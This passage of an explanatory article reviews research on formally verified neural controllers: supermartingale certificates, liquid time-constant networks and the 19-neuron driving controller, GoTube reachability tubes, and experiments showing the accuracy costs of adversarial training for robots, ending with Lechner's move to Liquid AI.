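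The 2021 paper assumed that the system never leaves the target region once inside. That holds in the worked example, but if the pushes were 0.11 instead of 0.1, a state at 0.19 could move out of the region to 0.205. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues removed the assumption in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022). Žikelić supervised Ansaripour as an intern. Their certificate must also decrease in part of the target region, which keeps the probability of leaving again below some q < 1. The probability of leaving N times is then at most q^N, which shrinks to zero as N grows, so the system eventually stays. They demonstrated the method on two tasks.

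### Grid size and model error

All these systems have two variables, and the main objection to the method is that it may not be practical for systems with many more. With 200 cells along each axis, a grid has 40,000 cells in two dimensions and 6.4 × 10¹³ in six. At a million cells per second, one pass over the larger grid would take about two years, and the loop usually needs several passes. A drone has at least six variables for position and orientation alone. Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Adaptive grids reduce the number of cells, but they do not remove the exponential growth in general.

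The proof also depends on a correct model, which here includes the probability distribution of the disturbance. If the pushes in the worked example were 0.2 instead of 0.1, x² would rise by 0.01 on average at the edge of the target, and the proof would no longer apply. Chatterjee and colleagues justify random disturbances partly as a way to allow for imperfect models, but this helps only as far as the assumed distribution covers the actual errors.

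*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) addresses the problem of size by splitting a long task into stages and certifying a controller for each. The probabilities multiply, so five stages proved at 90% each guarantee only 59% overall. The paper therefore derives a better bound from certificates whose value shrinks on average by a factor at each step, instead of by a fixed amount. If V at least halves on average at each step and the unsafe set is at least three steps away, the bound on the probability of failure halves three times, for example from a tenth to an eightieth.

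Another response is to check fewer states. In 2025 Henzinger and colleagues did this by verifying certificates while the system runs, so that a monitor needs to examine only the states the system could reach soon, not the whole state space. The drawback is that problems are found only during operation, when there may be little time to react. The group has also worked on using a monitor's observations to repair a controller and its certificate, much as the loop uses counterexamples. This matters most when the equations are wrong or unknown, because the observations come from the real system.

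### Certificates from other groups

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), by Badings and colleagues, addresses a weakness of the original method. It also builds on reach-avoid supermartingales and verifies on a grid with Lipschitz constants, but it works with the logarithm of V. The advantage is clear at high probabilities. To prove 99.9999%, V has to climb from 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe set, which makes it steep and the grid very fine. Its logarithm only has to climb from 0 to about 14.

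Certificates for systems that move in steps do not cover what happens between the steps. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), Neustroev worked with Giacobbe and Lukina, both formerly in Henzinger's group, to extend the method to systems described by stochastic differential equations, in which the state changes continuously under continuous random disturbance. They show that a step-by-step approximation can decay at a different rate from the system it stands for, so a proof about one does not carry over to the other. The central argument still holds. If V is at most α at the start and at least β in the unsafe set, the probability of success is at least 1 − α/β, which is again 0.9 for values of 1 and 10. Their certificate also gives a probability that the system stays in the target afterwards.

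*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) extends the approach to requirements about unending behaviour, such as that a robot must return to its charger again and again. Its proof rule uses stochastic invariants, from Žikelić's internship paper. The paper also addresses the looseness in the worked example by proving that suitable certificates exist for bounds as close as desired to the true probability, though finding them is a separate problem. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) looks for certificates among the value functions of reinforcement learning, which give the total reward a controller can expect from each state. The rewards in its proofs favour visits to one set of states and penalize visits to another. If training already produces such a function, a separate network for the certificate may be unnecessary.

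Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford has pursued a parallel line of research. Abate (2025) argues in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that certificates may avoid the explosion in size that comes from replacing a system with a finite model. This is only partly true of neural supermartingales so far, because Žikelić and colleagues need no finite model but still check their certificates on a grid.

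Henzinger has since extended the idea beyond controllers. In a January 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM*, subtitled "Learn but verify", he, Barrett and Seshia call the general approach certifiable machine learning. Verification is the bottleneck in the work on controllers, because engineers have little use for a certificate that takes two years to check.

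## What came of the work with Daniela Rus and Radu Grosu?

One way to avoid slow verification is to build controllers small enough for people to understand. Lechner worked on this with Grosu and Rus while he was Henzinger's student. Grosu had published on bounding the solutions of differential equations before Lechner came to ISTA. Through Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, Lechner had access to driving data, a simulator and a test track for self-driving cars.

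### A car steered by 19 neurons

This work drew on *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (March 2018), six months before joining ISTA, Lechner retuned the circuit that makes the worm recoil from a tap so that it could park a small robot. Henzinger co-authored a follow-up in 2019 and the best-known paper in this line of work, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020 and introduced neural circuit policies for steering a car. ISTA lists the 2020 paper's authors as Lechner, Ramin Hasani, Alexander Amini, Henzinger, Rus and Grosu.

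The neurons in these networks change continuously over time. In *FLUID* (2026), the equation for a neuron's state x has the form

dx/dt = −x/τ + f · (A − x).

Here τ and A are constants, and f is a number that a small learned function computes from the neuron's state and its inputs. The first term makes x fade towards zero, and the second pulls it towards A. Suppose τ is 1 second and A is 1. When f is 0, x fades with a time constant of 1 second, meaning it covers about 63% of the distance to its resting value in that time. When f is 9, x approaches 0.9 with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The neuron therefore reacts quickly to some inputs and slowly to others, which is why researchers call its time constant "liquid".

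If f is never negative, x also cannot leave the range from 0 to 1 once it is inside, because the equation never makes x decrease at 0 or increase at 1. The range is an invariant, like the middle of the lane in the earlier example, but it limits only the neuron's value, not where the car goes.

*Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020) presented this model as a general-purpose network and reported that it was stable and bounded. Rus and Grosu were co-authors, but Henzinger was not. He also did not co-author the closed-form version that Hasani, Lechner and others published in 2022. Liquid networks normally need a numerical solver to work through the differential equation in small steps. The closed-form version replaces the solver with an approximate formula. According to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), it is equally accurate and needs much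 less computation.

The wiring also follows the worm's. Sensory neurons feed interneurons, these feed command neurons, and the command neurons drive the motor neurons. Most links run forwards, but many loops around the command neurons give the network a short-term memory. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that close to 90% of possible connections are missing from the worm's wiring. The car's controller received 32 features that a convolutional network extracted from the camera image. It had 19 neurons and 253 synapses. If every feature and every neuron fed every neuron, there would be 969 connections.

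The team tested the controller on lane-keeping. Its errors on training and test data were comparable to those of larger networks, according to Yuan (2020), although the whole system, including the part that processes images, was 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning* adds that such controllers can drive on unfamiliar routes and cope with corrupted images. The controller's main advantages were therefore its small size and tolerance of noise, not its accuracy under normal conditions.

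"Auditable" meant that people could inspect how the network reached a decision. Hasani, quoted in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), said that the network focused on the kerb and the horizon, and that the researchers could identify what each cell contributed. Such inspection helps engineers find mistakes, but it is not a proof, because it covers only the images that someone looks at. A proof would also have to cover the convolutional network, which is much larger than the 19 neurons it feeds. Proving that the car stays in its lane would also require a model of the car and the road.

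### Bounding trajectories with GoTube

Even the 19 neurons are hard to verify, because their equations generally can't be solved exactly. Verification tools therefore compute a tube that contains all trajectories from a given ball of starting states. Most tools work in short steps. At each step they enclose the reachable states in a simple shape, then start the next step from that whole shape, including the space that no trajectory reaches. This extra space grows from step to step until the tube is too wide to be useful, a problem called the wrapping effect.

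Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, avoid this by following every sampled trajectory from its original starting point. Hasani, Rus, Henzinger, Scott Smolka and Grosu were the other authors. For each moment at which they want a bound, the method has four steps:

1. Pick random starting points on the surface of the initial ball. The surface is enough, because trajectories cannot cross, so the ones that start inside stay enclosed by the ones that start on it.
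2. Follow each trajectory numerically and record its distance d from the trajectory that starts at the centre. If m is the largest distance, propose a ball of radius μm, where μ is slightly above 1, for example 1.1.
3. Around each sampled point, calculate a cap, which is a patch of the surface from which no trajectory should end up outside the proposed ball.
4. Add more samples until the caps cover enough of the surface to reach the chosen confidence, such as 99%.

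The radius r of a cap comes from the equation λr + Δr² = μm − d. The left side bounds how much farther out a trajectory can end if it starts a distance r from the sampled point. λ measures how strongly the system stretches small differences near that point, and Δ measures how quickly the stretching can vary across the surface. Suppose the farthest sample ends at distance m = 1, with μ = 1.1, λ = 2 and Δ = 5. A sample that ends at distance d = 0.8 gets a cap of radius 0.116, while the farthest sample gets one of radius 0.045. A larger μ makes all the caps larger, so the method needs fewer samples but produces a looser tube.

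The value of Δ is estimated from the samples, which is one reason the result is statistical. In the work on supermartingales, chance was part of the system, and the proof that at least 90% of runs succeed was itself certain. GoTube instead deals with systems that involve no chance, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of samples. At 99% confidence, up to one calculation in a hundred may produce a ball that is too small, and the user cannot tell which. The theorem also covers only one moment at a time, so the confidence that every ball in a long tube is large enough may be lower.

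GoTube gives up certainty, but it can handle problems that the older tools could not. Gruenbacher and colleagues compared it with Flow*, CAPD, LRT and LRT-NG, all of which give deterministic guarantees. Over short periods, GoTube produced the smallest tube on three of five classical systems, including one tie. The difference was much greater for neural networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. The table gives the average volume of the tube, with GoTube at 95% confidence.

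| Controller | Time covered | LRT-NG | GoTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard continuous-time network | 1 s | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Standard continuous-time network | 10 s | failed | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Liquid network | 0.35 s | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Liquid network | 10 s | failed | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ |

The other three tools failed in all four cases. Gruenbacher, Lechner, Grosu and others developed LRT-NG, the strongest competitor, without Henzinger. The comparison somewhat favours GoTube, because its bounds may occasionally be wrong and can therefore be tighter than bounds that must always hold. But none of the tested tools produced a deterministic bound for the ten-second tasks.

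GoTube can cover any finite period the user chooses but, unlike an invariant, it cannot cover all future time. The number of samples also grows steeply with the number of variables, and the largest network in the experiments had 16 variables. *TubeDAgger* (2025) later used GoTube to bound the states that an expert controller visits, as part of a method for training another controller with fewer interventions by the expert.

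### Does adversarial training help robots?

Instead of checking a network after training, engineers can try to train it to be robust from the start. Standard training adjusts a network f to minimise its average loss L over n examples,

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct answer for input xᵢ. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss that a small change δ to the input can cause:

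(1/n) Σ max L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with no entry of δ larger than ε.

For images, ε is the largest change allowed to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Finding the true maximum of the loss is as hard as verification, so the training program takes a few steps in the direction that increases the loss fastest. This makes the network harder to fool but does not guarantee its robustness.

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues generalised the adversarial training objective to express safety requirements. Their "safety-domain training" adds a penalty for the worst loss over any set of inputs for which the engineer knows the right response. If the penalty is computed with interval bounds instead of a quick search for the worst input, it is an upper limit on the worst loss, and the requirement provably holds once the penalty is low enough.

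Grosu, Rus and Henzinger co-wrote a paper comparing standard and adversarial training on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One of the robot's networks recognises the gestures that switch it on and off. With standard training, this network made two errors in seven test scenarios, which included direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask. It also made two errors after adversarial training with ε = 1, but 18 with ε = 2, a change to the input that people cannot see.

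The second network turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movement commands. It had to learn never to drive forwards when something was within 20 centimetres. The mildest version of this requirement applied only if three neighbouring laser beams detected the obstacle, while the stricter versions applied if a single beam did. With standard training, the robot completed all seven scenarios, although an attacker could make it drive into a large object 10 centimetres away. The certified networks were immune to this attack but completed only five, four and none of the scenarios as the requirement became stricter.

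The third task, which came later, was simulated driving. A network trained on images from summer and winter estimated the curvature of the road ahead, and the simulator steered accordingly. Lechner reports the number of crashes in 100 drives for each condition:

| Condition | Standard training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Winter | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 51 |
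| Autumn (not in training data) | 1 | 30 | 40 | 61 | 85 |
| Night (not in training data) | 36 | 78 | 78 | 93 | 87 |

At ε = 1, the network drove perfectly in familiar conditions, but in autumn it crashed 30 times instead of once. A developer who tested it only in summer and winter would have missed the problem.

Lechner explains such results by distinguishing three kinds of error:

- A **transient error** is an isolated mistake among similar inputs that the network handles well. It may do no harm, like the car missed in a single frame, but a robot arm that drops a heavy object needs to be wrong only once.
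- A **conditional error** affects a whole region of inputs, such as images taken at night, while performance elsewhere remains good.
- A **systematic error** affects all inputs. In the 2021 paper, this meant that the loss exceeded a threshold everywhere. The thesis instead divides the average loss by the largest loss, so that a value near 1 indicates evenly spread errors.

The mistakes with gestures were scattered across the scenarios, which suggests transient errors. The certified robots failed only when driving forwards, close to the situations that the safety requirement covered. Lechner classes these failures as conditional, like the crashes in autumn. The 2021 paper also contains a theorem that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors, but it assumes that the training loss remains above the limit enforced on the safety domains. The theorem's conclusion follows largely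 from this assumption, so the experiments are better evidence.

Nobody attacked the robot or the simulated car in these experiments, so they measured the drawbacks of adversarial training but not whether it could prevent an accident during an attack. Whether the drawbacks are acceptable depends on how likely an attack is, and the case against adversarial training is strong for a robot that is rarely attacked.

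### Did newer methods change the result?

Lechner, Amini, Rus and Henzinger repeated the comparison with 456 models in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022; journal version 2023). They tried larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, stronger limits on the size of the weights, and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training.

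In driving, the transformer reduced the crashes at ε = 8 from 12 to 4 in summer and from 51 to 5 in winter, but it still crashed 78 times in autumn and 64 times at night. Across all four conditions, the best network with standard training crashed in 37 of 400 drives, while the best adversarially trained one in the thesis's tables crashed in 92. For the laser-guided robot, making the network 16 times larger raised its accuracy under the mildest safety requirement from 75.1% to 78.7%, just below the 80% it seemed to need in physical tests.

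Lechner and colleagues conclude that the lost accuracy still outweighs the gained robustness "by an order of magnitude", but their results for gestures do not support that ratio. The attacks in the table change each colour value by up to 8.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | ε = 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
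| Small transformer | standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer | standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer | ε = 8, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Accuracy under attack can be higher than ordinary accuracy because it is measured on a separate set of images that more closely resemble the training data. ResNet50, a convolutional network, lost 25 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and gained 75 points of accuracy under attack. The large transformer with weight perturbation was only about five points less accurate than the best standard network, yet it withstood most attacks. Those attacks came from a quick search, so a stronger search might defeat the network more often. Elsewhere, the paper uses "order of magnitude" to compare the drawbacks of adversarial training with the improvements from the newer techniques, which is a different and more defensible claim.

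The 2022 results for driving and the certified robot therefore agree with the earlier verdict, but the gesture results are much more encouraging than the study's conclusion suggests. Lechner and colleagues expected that combining several techniques might eventually close the gap. In 2024 Lechner, Henzinger, Rus and others returned to one of those techniques, larger networks, in a paper on how they help controllers trained on recorded images work in a closed loop. That paper addresses a related question but does not settle whether adversarial training is worthwhile.

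### Lechner at MIT and Liquid AI

After his PhD, Lechner moved to MIT to work with Rus, and the two continued to collaborate with Henzinger's group, including on the paper about training quantized networks. In 2023 he co-founded Liquid AI and became its chief technology officer. On his website, last updated in July 2025, he describes the company's aim as building efficient AI models of every size and reports a funding round led by AMD, Shopify, Samsung and G42 that valued the company at $2.3 billion. He was still a research affiliate in Rus's laboratory at the time.

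Despite the company's name, its LFM2 language models do not use liquid neurons. They have no differential equation for each neuron and no variable time constant. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), most of their layers are short convolutions, which combine each word or word fragment with a few of its neighbours. These layers also contain gates, factors that strengthen or weaken a signal. A few other layers use attention, the standard mechanism for relating distant parts of a text. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* calls the models "liquid-inspired", and the gates do have a counterpart in the factor f of the liquid neuron.

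Liquid AI chose this design through an automated search that tested candidates on the kind of hardware they would run on. The criteria balanced output quality against speed and memory use, and did not include formal verification. Liquid AI could not simply have added Lechner's earlier methods, because the models are far too large. Lechner tested the fastest SMT encoding in his thesis on a network with 52,650 parameters, while the smallest LFM2 model has about 350 million.
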